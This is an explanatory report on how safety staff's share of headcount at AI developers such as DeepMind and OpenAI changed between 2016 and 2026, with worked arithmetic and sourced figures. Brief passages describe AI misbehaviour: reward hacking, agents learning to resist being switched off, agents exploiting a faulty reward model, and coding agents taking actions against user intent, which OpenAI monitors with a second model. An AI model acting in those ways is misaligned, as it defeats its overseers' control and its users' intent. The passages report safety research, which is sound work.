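# How safety's share of AI developers' resources changed as the companies grew, 2016 to 2026

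## What is counted, and how a safety team can grow while its share falls

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. Much of it is done inside the companies that build the most capable models. In 2016 those companies were small research laboratories, or units within larger firms, and a handful of their researchers worked on safety. By 2026 the largest had thousands of employees, including sales, legal and data-centre staff. Their safety teams had grown too, but whether they grew as fast as the companies depends a good deal on who counts as a safety worker.

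Staff are the best-documented resource. Developers disclose much less about compute, the processing power used to train and run models, although in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to safety.

### The developers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that registered its shares for sale, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its models in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Elon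 Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, sells OpenAI's models and trains some of its own.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on their safety practices, also covers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. Very little is public about staffing at those four.

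### What safety staff do

*Core safety staff* are people who work full time on alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability testing or closely related research. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers and users want. OpenAI, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that it had been training agents (models that take actions, such as running code) to report their own misbehaviour. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, and one OpenAI project does this for reward models, the separate models that score answers during training. Dangerous-capability testers check whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a network. OpenAI's testers gave gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, extra training on biological and hacking tasks to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it.

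The closely related research includes AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is untrustworthy. At OpenAI, for example, a second model reads the full record of what the company's internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent.

*Broad safety staff* are the core staff plus the people who build safeguards, enforce usage rules or work on safety policy. One safeguard is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained from a written set of rules to screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Enforcement staff find and cut off customers who use a model for purposes such as fraud or propaganda, and OpenAI publishes regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted. Policy staff work on documents such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers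 what the company will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Information security, the protection of a company's own computers and models from intruders, counts only where a source explicitly includes it. This can be hard to tell when a source gives only a team's name. Meta named an "AI Security Team" among its safety teams, which might defend servers or attack models to find their weak points.

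The line between core and broad safety work has also moved over the decade. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The researchers regarded it as alignment research. The Future of Life Institute now lists the technique under "immediate product safety", alongside jailbreak prevention (stopping users from talking a model out of its rules) and separate from forward-looking research such as interpretability. A researcher who had worked only on this technique since 2017 might well have dropped out of the core count without changing jobs.

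The choice of definition can change a small team's count from several people to none. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks each company for its full-time-equivalent technical safety staff, with each person counted once, in their main team. In July 2025 xAI told the Institute (2025) that it had three AI safety engineers, who combined long-range research with work on jailbreaks and filters, and one person in product safety. The broad definition includes all four, plus any policy or enforcement staff, whom the survey question left out. At most three meet the core definition, and possibly none, since xAI did not describe any of the engineers as doing research full time. In 2026 Z.ai gave a figure of "10+", all in a team whose stated job is immediate product safety, so none of them would count as core.

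### The choice of denominator

The *safety share* is safety staff divided by total staff at the same date. Total staff is the usual denominator, mostly because companies and journalists report it. The alternative is research staff, meaning everyone who develops or studies models, including safety researchers.

Safety staff can be counted as a share of all staff or of research staff. The share of all staff measures how much of the company works on safety. The share of research staff is closer to what many critics care about, the balance between people making models more capable and people making them safe. Hiring a thousand salespeople lowers the share of all staff but doesn't change the share of research staff.

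This matters in practice because the companies have been hiring a lot of salespeople. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year before, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to ten hires or none, and listings don't show the current make-up of a company's staff. But if hiring follows the listings even roughly, total staff will grow much faster than research staff at both companies.

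Denain and Hutcheson found almost nothing about sales in Google DeepMind's job listings, because Google's existing sales organisation handles Gemini. Anthropic's total headcount therefore includes the people who sell Claude, while Google DeepMind's excludes those who sell Gemini. Comparing safety's share of staff at the two companies directly makes Google DeepMind's look too high relative to Anthropic's. Using all of Google as the denominator would be worse, since most of Google's employees have nothing to do with training frontier models.

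### The arithmetic

Write S for the number of safety staff and N for the number of all staff. Then:

share = S / N

A hypothetical lab has 100 employees at the first count, including 10 core safety staff. Some years later, it has 1,500 employees, including 60 core safety staff.

| | First count | Second count | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff (S) | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| All staff (N) | 100 | 1,500 | 15 |
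| Share (S / N) | 10% | 4% | 0.4 |

The new share equals the old share multiplied by the growth factor of S and divided by the growth factor of N: 10% × 6 / 15 = 4%. So the share falls whenever S grows by a smaller factor than N. The lab's managers could accurately announce that they had made the safety team six times bigger, even though its share had fallen by more than half. When a company says its safety team has doubled or tripled, readers also need N for the same two dates to work out how the share changed.

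A second measure is the *share of new hires*, the increase in S divided by the increase in N. Here it is 50 / 1,400, or 3.6%. The name is slightly loose because these are net increases. The 50 could be 50 people hired, or 80 hired and 30 gone. The lab's later safety share is the average of its original share and its share of new hires, weighted by headcount. In this case, 100 positions at 10% and 1,400 at 3.6% average 4%. So a growing company's safety share falls exactly when its share of new hires is below its existing share. To stay at 10%, the lab would have had to add 140 safety staff instead of 50.

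A high starting share also fades quickly in a company that grows fifteenfold, because the original 100 positions then make up only a fifteenth of the weighted average. Even if all of the first 100 employees had worked on safety, the same later hiring would have left the lab with 150 safety staff, or 10% of the total.

Starting shares are somewhat unreliable because a few people can change them a lot. Four more or fewer safety staff change the share by four percentage points at a lab of 100, but by only about a quarter of a point at a lab of 1,500. If the hypothetical lab had started with 6 safety staff instead of 10, its share would have fallen from 6% to 4%, a fairly mild decline. Figures for the early years of real labs are based on similarly small numbers.

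Safety's share in this example could stay the same if it were measured against research staff alone. Suppose that 50 of the first 100 employees were researchers, and 300 of the later 1,500. Safety staff would then be 10 of 50 researchers at the first count and 60 of 300 at the second, which is 20% both times. The fall from 10% to 4% of all employees would come entirely from hiring outside research. Safety researchers may still have lost influence, because four in five employees now do something other than research.

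Changing the definition between the two counts can hide this fall. The larger lab also employs 90 people who build and run safeguards. If it includes them only in the second count, S becomes 150, the share is 150 / 1,500, and the lab is back at 10% without having hired anybody. That comparison is wrong because it sets a core count from one date against a broad count from another. If 5 of the original 100 employees did safeguards work, the share fell under both definitions, from 15% to 10% on the broad one and from 10% to 4% on the core one. If nobody did safeguards work at the start, perhaps because the lab had no product to guard, the broad share really was 10% both times, while the core share still fell to 4%. In that case, the lab's safety work shifted from research towards protecting a product.

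### How a share can move

The table shows the effect of each route in turn on the invented lab, starting from its second count of 60 core safety staff out of 1,500.

| Route | What happens | Effect on S and N | The lab's share, starting from 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilution | The rest of the company grows faster than the safety staff | S steady or rising, N rising faster | 300 hires, none in safety: 60 / 1,800 = 3.3% |
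| Attrition | Safety staff leave and nobody replaces them | S and N fall by the same number | 15 leave: 45 / 1,485 = 3.0% |
| Transfer | Safety staff leave for another developer | S and N fall here and rise there | 15 go: 3.0% here, and a higher share at the other company |
| Closure | A named unit ends | Depends on where its members go | Unit of 15: still 4% if they join other safety teams, 3.0% if they move to product work or leave |
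| Merger into research | Safety staff move under the managers who develop models | Neither changes on the day | Still 4%, but outsiders lose the unit they could count |
| Layoff | The company dismisses staff | N falls, and S falls if safety staff are among those dismissed | 300 go: 4.5% if 6 of them are safety staff, 2.5% if 30 are |
| Reclassification | The company or an observer changes which jobs count as safety | S changes on paper, N does not | 90 safeguards staff added: 150 / 1,500 = 10% |

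Dilution is the least visible way for safety's share to fall. Nobody resigns or loses a job, and the safety team may be hiring every month, so journalists have no event to report. Dilution can also have the largest effect, because a company can multiply its total staff many times over, while departures are limited to the people already on the safety team.

Departures get far more coverage, but a list of names is weak evidence about S. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI after the two heads of its "superalignment" team resigned. The team was to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. Those ten departures lowered S by ten only if OpenAI hired no one in their place. Fortune (2025) noted that one of the two heads, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic, so his move took one person from OpenAI's count and added one to Anthropic's. S also doesn't reflect experience, so it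 stays the same when a new graduate replaces a team's leader.

When a company closes a safety team, the effect on safety's share depends on what each member does next. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Assuming the report is correct, safety's share would have fallen if the members moved to building products, but might not have changed if they continued the same work under other managers.

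A merger into research is harder to track, because outsiders can no longer check a departmental total for safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, both describe OpenAI putting its safety and research teams under a single executive in July 2026. Such a merger may not change anyone's work at first, but researchers can later drift from safety projects to capability projects without changing teams.

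A layoff can raise or lower safety's share of staff. In the invented lab, safety staff are 4% of the total, so a cut of 300 people leaves the share unchanged if 12 of them work on safety. The share falls if the cut includes more than 12 safety staff and rises if it includes fewer. A rising share is therefore not always good for safety work, since the safety team may have shrunk.

At real companies, several of these changes happen in the same year. A lab might lose 15 safety researchers, hire 25, relabel a dozen engineers and double its sales force, and the public usually learns only one of those facts.

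### One lab and all labs together

Safety's share across the whole industry can rise while its share at any one company falls, or the reverse. If a second invented lab has 100 safety staff among 500 employees (20%), then together with the first lab's 60 among 1,500, the two labs have 160 among 2,000, or 8%.

Suppose the first lab then triples to 4,500 employees and raises its safety staff to 225, a share of 5%. The second grows only to 600, with 126 safety staff, or 21%. Each lab's share has risen, but their combined share has fallen from 8% to 6.9% (351 of 5,100 employees) because most of the growth was at the lab with the lower share. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

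The combined share can also rise while each lab's share falls. If the first lab stays at 1,500 employees and its safety staff falls to 57 (3.8%), while the second triples to 1,500 employees and has 285 safety staff (19%), the combined share rises to 11.4%. Fast growth at a company with many safety researchers can therefore raise the industry's share even as the company's own share falls.

When safety staff move from one company to another, a combined count that includes both companies does not change. The best-known combined count is Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's rough estimate of 373 safety staff at four labs, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). One reason to be careful with it is that a single total cannot show which lab gained or lost staff.

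### The public record

No developer is known to publish annual safety headcounts using a fixed definition. The available evidence is a mixture of press reports, company statements, official filings and outside tallies.

Most of the dated numbers for single teams come from press reports, which often rely on current or former employees. These employees may know their own part of the company well and the rest poorly, and reporters seldom say what "safety" covered. Companies have full staff lists, but they choose when to make statements and what to include in them. The two kinds of source can contradict each other even on whether a team exists, as in the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team.

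Filings are the most dependable source for N, the total number of employees. US securities rules require a company that is going public to describe its workforce, including the number of employees, where that matters to investors. They do not require it to say how many of those employees work on safety, so a filing can provide N without the safety headcount needed to calculate the share.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is the closest thing to a standard question about safety staffing put to every developer, but the answers contain little detail. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) replied for the July 2025 edition of the institute's index (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Zhipu called its safety staffing confidential, and OpenAI mentioned "multiple teams" without giving a number. For the July 2026 edition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers, and the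 index contains no answer from Google DeepMind to that question. xAI, which had given a figure in 2025, did not return the survey. No company gave a number in both editions, so comparing them cannot show how any safety team changed in size.

Other outsiders have relied on public information. They can count employees by job title, though a "research engineer" may or may not work on safety, or they can measure something other than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures safety's share of the labs' publications. Publications are easy to check, but companies have commercial reasons to keep their capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide their safety research. A lab could raise its safety share on this measure by publishing less of its other research.

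## The starting point: safety researchers in small labs, 2016 to 2020

At the end of 2016 DeepMind had between 350 and 400 employees, and three or four of them worked on safety. OpenAI had perhaps 50 employees and about one safety researcher. These rough figures are the earliest from which either lab's safety share can be calculated. Total staff numbers exist for some years up to 2020, but no later count of safety researchers at either lab has been found.

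### What the first safety researchers did

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed safety problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. Its lead authors were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (a side effect), or earn its reward by covering up a mess it should have cleaned (reward hacking). It might stick a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new ways to clean (unsafe exploration), or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in (distributional shift). Its owner would have time to check only a little of its work, so it would have to learn from sparse supervision (scalable oversight).

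The paper set an agenda for the field, but no single lab had a team behind it. Only one of the six authors, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI when it was published. Amodei joined later in 2016 and led OpenAI's safety work. In March 2017, a foundation that funds work on AI risk identified a third author, Paul Christiano, as an OpenAI researcher (Open Philanthropy, 2017). ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax returns, lists Olah among the best-paid staff for 2019. So within three years, four of the six had worked at OpenAI.

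DeepMind's safety research became visible at about the same time. A paper on "safely interruptible" agents, whose lead author was DeepMind's Laurent Orseau, appeared in June 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind*. An agent trained by reward may learn to avoid being switched off if it loses reward each time, and the paper set out a way to interrupt an agent without teaching it to resist. Business Insider later reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, but could not establish when the group had formed.

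In 2017 researchers from both labs published joint work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leike described the experiments in an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to raise its score from the reward model. The team used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code but easy to recognise on video.

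They also found that training could go wrong if people stopped giving feedback partway through. The agent drifted into behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on. The reward model still gave confident scores, many of them wrong, and the agent learned to do odd things that scored well.

By the end of 2019 this work had grown into several teams. In Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike described DeepMind's technical AGI safety team as having roughly three parts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) One subteam modelled the incentives an agent would have in different situations. Another studied how existing agents made decisions, partly by looking inside their neural networks. The third, led by Leike, was trying to extend the 2017 method to harder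 tasks. He said people elsewhere in DeepMind worked on fairness, interpretability and neural network verification, so a count of his own team would have missed some core safety staff.

### DeepMind's early share

The best source for the number of safety researchers in 2016 is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of spending by organisations trying to reduce the risk from very advanced AI. It estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of 3 to 4 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. The estimate came from anecdotal information about hiring, and DeepMind did not confirm it, but it fits the three names that Business Insider reported.

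Figures for DeepMind's total staff in December 2016 differ slightly. A DeepMind job advert from that month gave "over 350 employees" (quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*), while Business Insider's *Alphabet's DeepMind unit could be expanded to 1,000 people* (2016) put the figure at around 400. DeepMind's core safety share was therefore about 1%, ranging from 0.75% (three researchers out of 400) to 1.1% (four out of 350).

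The figure is slightly higher when measured against research staff. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in December 2017 that the lab had over 700 employees, more than 400 of them with PhDs. If the proportion was the same a year earlier, DeepMind had 200 to 230 PhDs at the end of 2016, and the number of safety researchers was 1.3% to 2% of that. The number of PhDs is a rough proxy for research staff, because not every researcher has one.

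Headcounts become sparse after 2017. DeepMind's UK accounts for that year gave staff costs but no staff numbers, which Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* called relatively unusual. Staff costs are a poor substitute for headcounts. They came to £200 million in 2017, or about £286,000 for each of 700 people, and rose to £398 million in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. At the 2017 rate, £398 million would have paid for nearly 1,400 people, but DeepMind had only about 1,000 when it filed its 2019 accounts in late 2020, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. Much of the extra money must have gone on higher pay per person.

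To keep safety's share at its 2016 level, DeepMind needed five to eight safety researchers by the end of 2017 and eight to eleven by late 2020. Three subteams of four people would have been enough. The share therefore probably held steady or rose, but this is a guess based on the team's structure, because Leike gave no headcount for any subteam.

The definition of safety staff mattered even at this stage. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a unit to study the ethical challenges of AI. It had eight people and planned to triple in a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Eight people out of 700 is 1.1%, about the same as the entire core share ten months earlier. None of the unit's work was core safety work. Some of its subjects would count as safety policy, and therefore as broad safety work, but others probably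 would not.

### OpenAI's early share

The 2016 figures for OpenAI are weaker. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* lists "OpenAI and GoogleBrain" at between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time equivalents, but doesn't specify whether that range is for each lab or for both combined.

OpenAI's total staff in 2016 has to be estimated from pay, because ProPublica's summary of that year's tax return gives wages but no headcount. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 return, gives both. It lists 113 employees and $13.2 million in wages, or about $117,000 each. At that average, the 2016 wage bill of $6.7 million would have covered 57 people. Excluding the $1.9 million paid to the research director, Ilya Sutskever, it would have covered about 41. The method is crude, since it gives about 125 people for 2017, more than the 113 OpenAI reported for 2018. A range of 40 to 60 for 2016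 is still plausible.

Half a researcher out of 60 employees is 0.8% of staff, and one and a half out of 40 is 3.8%. If the survey's figure covered OpenAI and Google Brain together, OpenAI's share could have been close to zero.

OpenAI's 2018 total of 113 employees is firmer, but nobody has published a count of its safety staff for that year. The total includes everyone who was on the payroll at any time in the year, so the number on a given day was probably lower. Amodei and Christiano both worked there, but a strict count of full-time safety staff would exclude Amodei, who had by then become a research director responsible for much more than safety. Counting only Christiano gives a minimum of 0.9% of staff. There were others, and a team of five would have been 4.4%, a team of ten 8.8%. Job titles in the tax return don't show how many there were, because OpenAI gave safety researchers and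 other researchers the same title, "Technical Staff".

| Date | Lab | Total staff | Core safety staff | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2016 | DeepMind | 350 to 400 | 3 to 4 | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| End of 2016 | OpenAI | 40 to 60, estimated from pay | 0.5 to 1.5, possibly including Google Brain | 0.8% to 3.8%, or lower |
| End of 2017 | DeepMind | Over 700 | No count found | Unknown |
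| 2018 | OpenAI | 113 over the year | No count found | At least 0.9% |
| Late 2020 | DeepMind | About 1,000 | No count found; three subteams in 2019 | Unknown |

### What one hire does to the share

In a lab of 50 people with one safety researcher, safety's share of the staff is 2%. Hiring a second raises the share to 2 out of 51, or 3.9%. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in early 2017, when Christiano joined Amodei and may have doubled the lab's safety share within a few weeks.

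DeepMind was big enough that one safety hire raised the share by only about a quarter of a percentage point, even though the safety team had just three or four researchers. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, most of them had arrived at the end of 2016. A count in early autumn might have found one safety researcher among 350 people, or 0.3%, while a count at New Year might have found about 1%. A chart of DeepMind's safety share could therefore start with a threefold rise or omit it, depending on the month of the first count.

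The same problem affects claims about growth since then. If a lab's safety team later reaches 60 people, it has grown 15-fold from a base of four, 20-fold from a base of three, or 40-fold from a base of one and a half.

### The 2018 charter and the 2019 restructuring

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI committed to research on making AGI safe. It also promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI warned that its work would need substantial resources, but the charter set no number or share of staff for safety, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether OpenAI was hiring enough safety researchers.

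ProPublica's figures from OpenAI's tax returns show that its spending rose from $28.7 million in 2017 to $51.5 million in 2018. Wages fell from $14.6 million, about half of spending, to $13.2 million, about a quarter. All of the increase therefore went on other things, probably in large part the computing power needed to train bigger models. Donors gave $49.9 million in 2018, but $20 million of that was a late payment of a pledge from the year before. The nonprofit's net assets fell from $7.1 million at the end of 2017 to $2.2 million at the end of 2018.

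In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, controlled by its nonprofit. Each investor's return was capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Employees could also hold a stake, which helped OpenAI compete for researchers with companies that paid partly in shares. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about 20 times what the nonprofit had taken in during 2018.

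After that, OpenAI could hire more people, in safety and in every other area, than donations would have supported. It also had investors to repay. In 2016 it had told the US tax authority that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. There is no public count of its safety researchers from before or after the change, so the immediate effect on safety's share is unknown.

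The restructuring also cut off the best source for OpenAI's total staff. The nonprofit transferred assets to OpenAI LP, according to Siviq's copy of a later return, and the payroll seems to have moved during 2019. That year Sutskever received $29,000 from the nonprofit and $234,000 from a related organisation. The nonprofit's reported headcount fell from 113 in 2018 to 11 in 2020 because nearly everyone now worked for a company that did not have to publish a return. The wage figures stop being useful for the same reason.

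### Were the early labs mostly about safety?

OpenAI's founders talked about safety a great deal, but most of the company's employees in 2016 did not work on it. The survey's highest estimate for that year is one and a half safety researchers, and a majority would have required at least 20. Even if the survey missed two out of every three safety researchers, they would have made up about 11% of employees at most.

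Open Philanthropy took a similar view when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, writing that most of the lab's work was on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". The foundation was in a good position to know, because Amodei and Christiano advised it and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI staff also reviewed the announcement before the foundation published it.

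Open Philanthropy made the grant for the sake of safety, but OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation instead offered $10 million a year in general support. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed that a safety researcher in industry cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. At that price, $10 million a year would have paid for 33 researchers, more than 20 times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2016. In return, Open Philanthropy expected influence through Karnofsky, who would join the board and oversee safety and governance with another director.

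In its tax return for 2018, OpenAI listed two technical accomplishments: a robot hand that could manipulate objects with unusual dexterity, and a system that beat a team of very strong players at the video game Dota 2. It also mentioned its charter and two appearances before Congress, but no safety research.

The founders' promise required the lab to build AI, since they had told the tax authority that they wanted to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. Many people who worried about the technology thought they could influence it only from inside a leading lab. Leike argued in 2019 that safety should not be left until later, and that alignment researchers had to be part of the project that built AGI. On this view, a small safety team at a strong lab could be worth more than a large one elsewhere.

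Most people working on long-term AI safety worked outside the AI developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that worked almost entirely on AI alignment theory, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. By the survey's estimates, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had between three and a half and seven safety researchers. More than 50 organisations had safety programmes that year and together spent about $6.6 million on them, well below OpenAI's total spending of $11.2 million.

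A better argument for calling early OpenAI a safety lab is that people concerned with safety held senior positions. By 2018 Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was a research director, and a funder who wanted more alignment research sat on the board. Safety researchers probably had influence out of proportion to their numbers, at least until Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. By staff count, which doesn't measure influence, safety's share was low from the beginning. It started at about 1% at DeepMind and about 4% at OpenAI, so it could fall from those levels by at most about one percentage point at DeepMind and four at OpenAI. If either lab's share ever fell by more than that, it must first have risen at some time after 2016.

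## Commercial hiring after ChatGPT: how OpenAI grew around its safety teams

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it probably had slightly fewer than 375 employees. In March 2026 it had about 4,500, so its safety staff would have had to grow about twelvefold to remain the same share of the company. The only known count of safety staff from OpenAI's side is about 200 people, in May 2026. If OpenAI had more than about 17 safety staff in early 2023, their share of the company has fallen since.

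### Total staff from ChatGPT's release to late 2026

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 by late that year. The figure of 770 is well supported. In November 2023, 738 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned a few days later. A press report in October 2024 put the total at about 1,700.

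The 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, which reported in March that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify their account. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, summarised the story for Bloomberg, and Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) carried Reuters' version. Both articles repeat the Financial Times report and do not independently confirm it.

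| Date | Total staff | Net new staff per month since the previous figure | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | Probably just under 375 | | Inferred from the February figure |
| February 2023 | 375 | | The Information |
| November 2023 | 770 | 44 | The Information |
| October 2024 | About 1,700 | 85 | Press report |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | 165 | Financial Times, via Republic World |
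| End of 2026 | 8,000 (planned) | 370 | Financial Times, via Republic World |

There is no dependable figure for OpenAI's headcount in 2025. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025), a page from a commercial tracker, gave 2,659 for July, while SQ Magazine gave 6,400 for the same month. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, the higher number is almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI would have had to lose 1,900 people in eight months. Unify's number is plausible, since steady growth from 1,700 to 4,500 would mean about 2,850 employees in July 2025. But Unify gives the past year's growth as 7.2% in one place and more than a third in another, which makes its headcount less trustworthy.

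The firmest number for 2025 covers only the UK, where OpenAI had an average of 110 employees, according to the company's UK accounts as reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026).

There is also no total for late 2026, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has come close to 8,000. The plan required a net gain of about 12 people a day, including weekends. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. If OpenAI goes public, its filing will probably include the missing headcount.

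OpenAI's headcount appears to have grown faster after ChatGPT's release. The company reported 113 employees for 2018, and its staff grew a little over threefold in the roughly four years to February 2023, or about 30% a year. Over the next three years, its staff more than doubled annually. Growth in the first of those three years was fairly ordinary for a well-funded AI company. The Information found that during 2023 Cohere, which also develops language models, grew from 150 to 275 people, and the video company Synthesia grew from 139 to 300.

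OpenAI kept growing at that rate because it could raise far more money. By late 2023 it had raised $11 billion in total. In February 2026 it announced ten times that amount in new investment and said that more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for work (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Serving those customers requires salespeople, support staff and engineers that an AI lab without products wouldn't need.

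### Whom OpenAI hired

Nobody outside OpenAI has a breakdown of its 4,500 employees by job. The best substitute is Denain and Hutcheson's study of job listings, published by the research group Epoch AI. In the year to March 2026, sales and related roles rose from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's openings, and they were the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Many of these jobs are technical. A forward deployed engineer, for example, helps a customer build the models into its own business. Roles like this, which help customers adopt AI, rose from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's openings and from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's. They account for six of the ten percentage points by which OpenAI's sales category grew. Just over half of OpenAI's sales openings were in the United States, and ten were for selling to government.

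The study gives percentages for most categories, but these can be roughly converted into numbers because the 21 openings connected with OpenAI's project to design its own chips made up 3% of the total. That implies about 700 openings in all, including around 200 in sales and 50 in research. Another 15 were for a consumer device and seven were for robotics, which together is nearly half the number in research.

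Denain and Hutcheson's study has no separate category for safety, so an alignment researcher's job might be counted under research and a safeguards engineer's under engineering. If safety made up 5% of openings, it would have had about 35 listings, but the study can't show whether the actual number was higher or lower. It also can't distinguish openings for new positions from openings to replace people who left.

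A newsletter analysis, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, does cover safety hiring, though on weaker evidence. It uses job listings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that an AI coding tool collected and classified, probably around the end of 2025. OpenAI's alignment team advertised no jobs, and those of its openings that the tool classified as safety were for ordinary security work. Anthropic had the most safety openings of the three, many for engineers to build safeguards into its products.

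This is weak evidence that safety's share of new hires at OpenAI was low. The newsletter found only seven research openings at OpenAI, while the Epoch study a few months later implied about 50. Perhaps OpenAI began recruiting more researchers early in 2026, the newsletter used a narrower category, or the tool missed some listings. The newsletter's figure for sales, about 40% of OpenAI's openings, is higher than Epoch's partly because it included marketing and partnerships. Alignment researchers are also a small community, so a company can fill a job through personal contacts without posting it.

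OpenAI's senior recruits in 2026 also included commercial executives, such as the global marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). The same list included a prominent AI researcher from Meta, so OpenAI was still competing for scientists. The Financial Times reported that most of the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add in 2026 would work in areas such as product development, research and sales.

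Some employees noticed the change from inside. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its readiness for AGI, described it in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. NeuronFeed quotes Campbell as saying that OpenAI was very research-focused when she arrived, and "over time it became more like a product-focused organization". Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, as the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported, so they presumably expected her to criticise OpenAI. But her account matches the job listings. (The jury found that Musk had sued too late.)

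### How many safety staff a constant share required

To make safety staff 5% of the company, to take an arbitrary share, OpenAI would have needed 19 of them in February 2023 and 225 by March 2026. The table also includes 4.4%, which is the share that 200 safety staff make up in a company of 4,500.

| Date | Total staff | Safety staff at 5% | Safety staff at 4.4% | Count of broad safety staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
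| February 2023 | 375 | 19 | 17 | None found |
| November 2023 | 770 | 39 | 34 | None found |
| October 2024 | 1,700 | 85 | 76 | None found |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | 225 | 200 | About 200 (in May) |
| End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 400 | 356 | None found |

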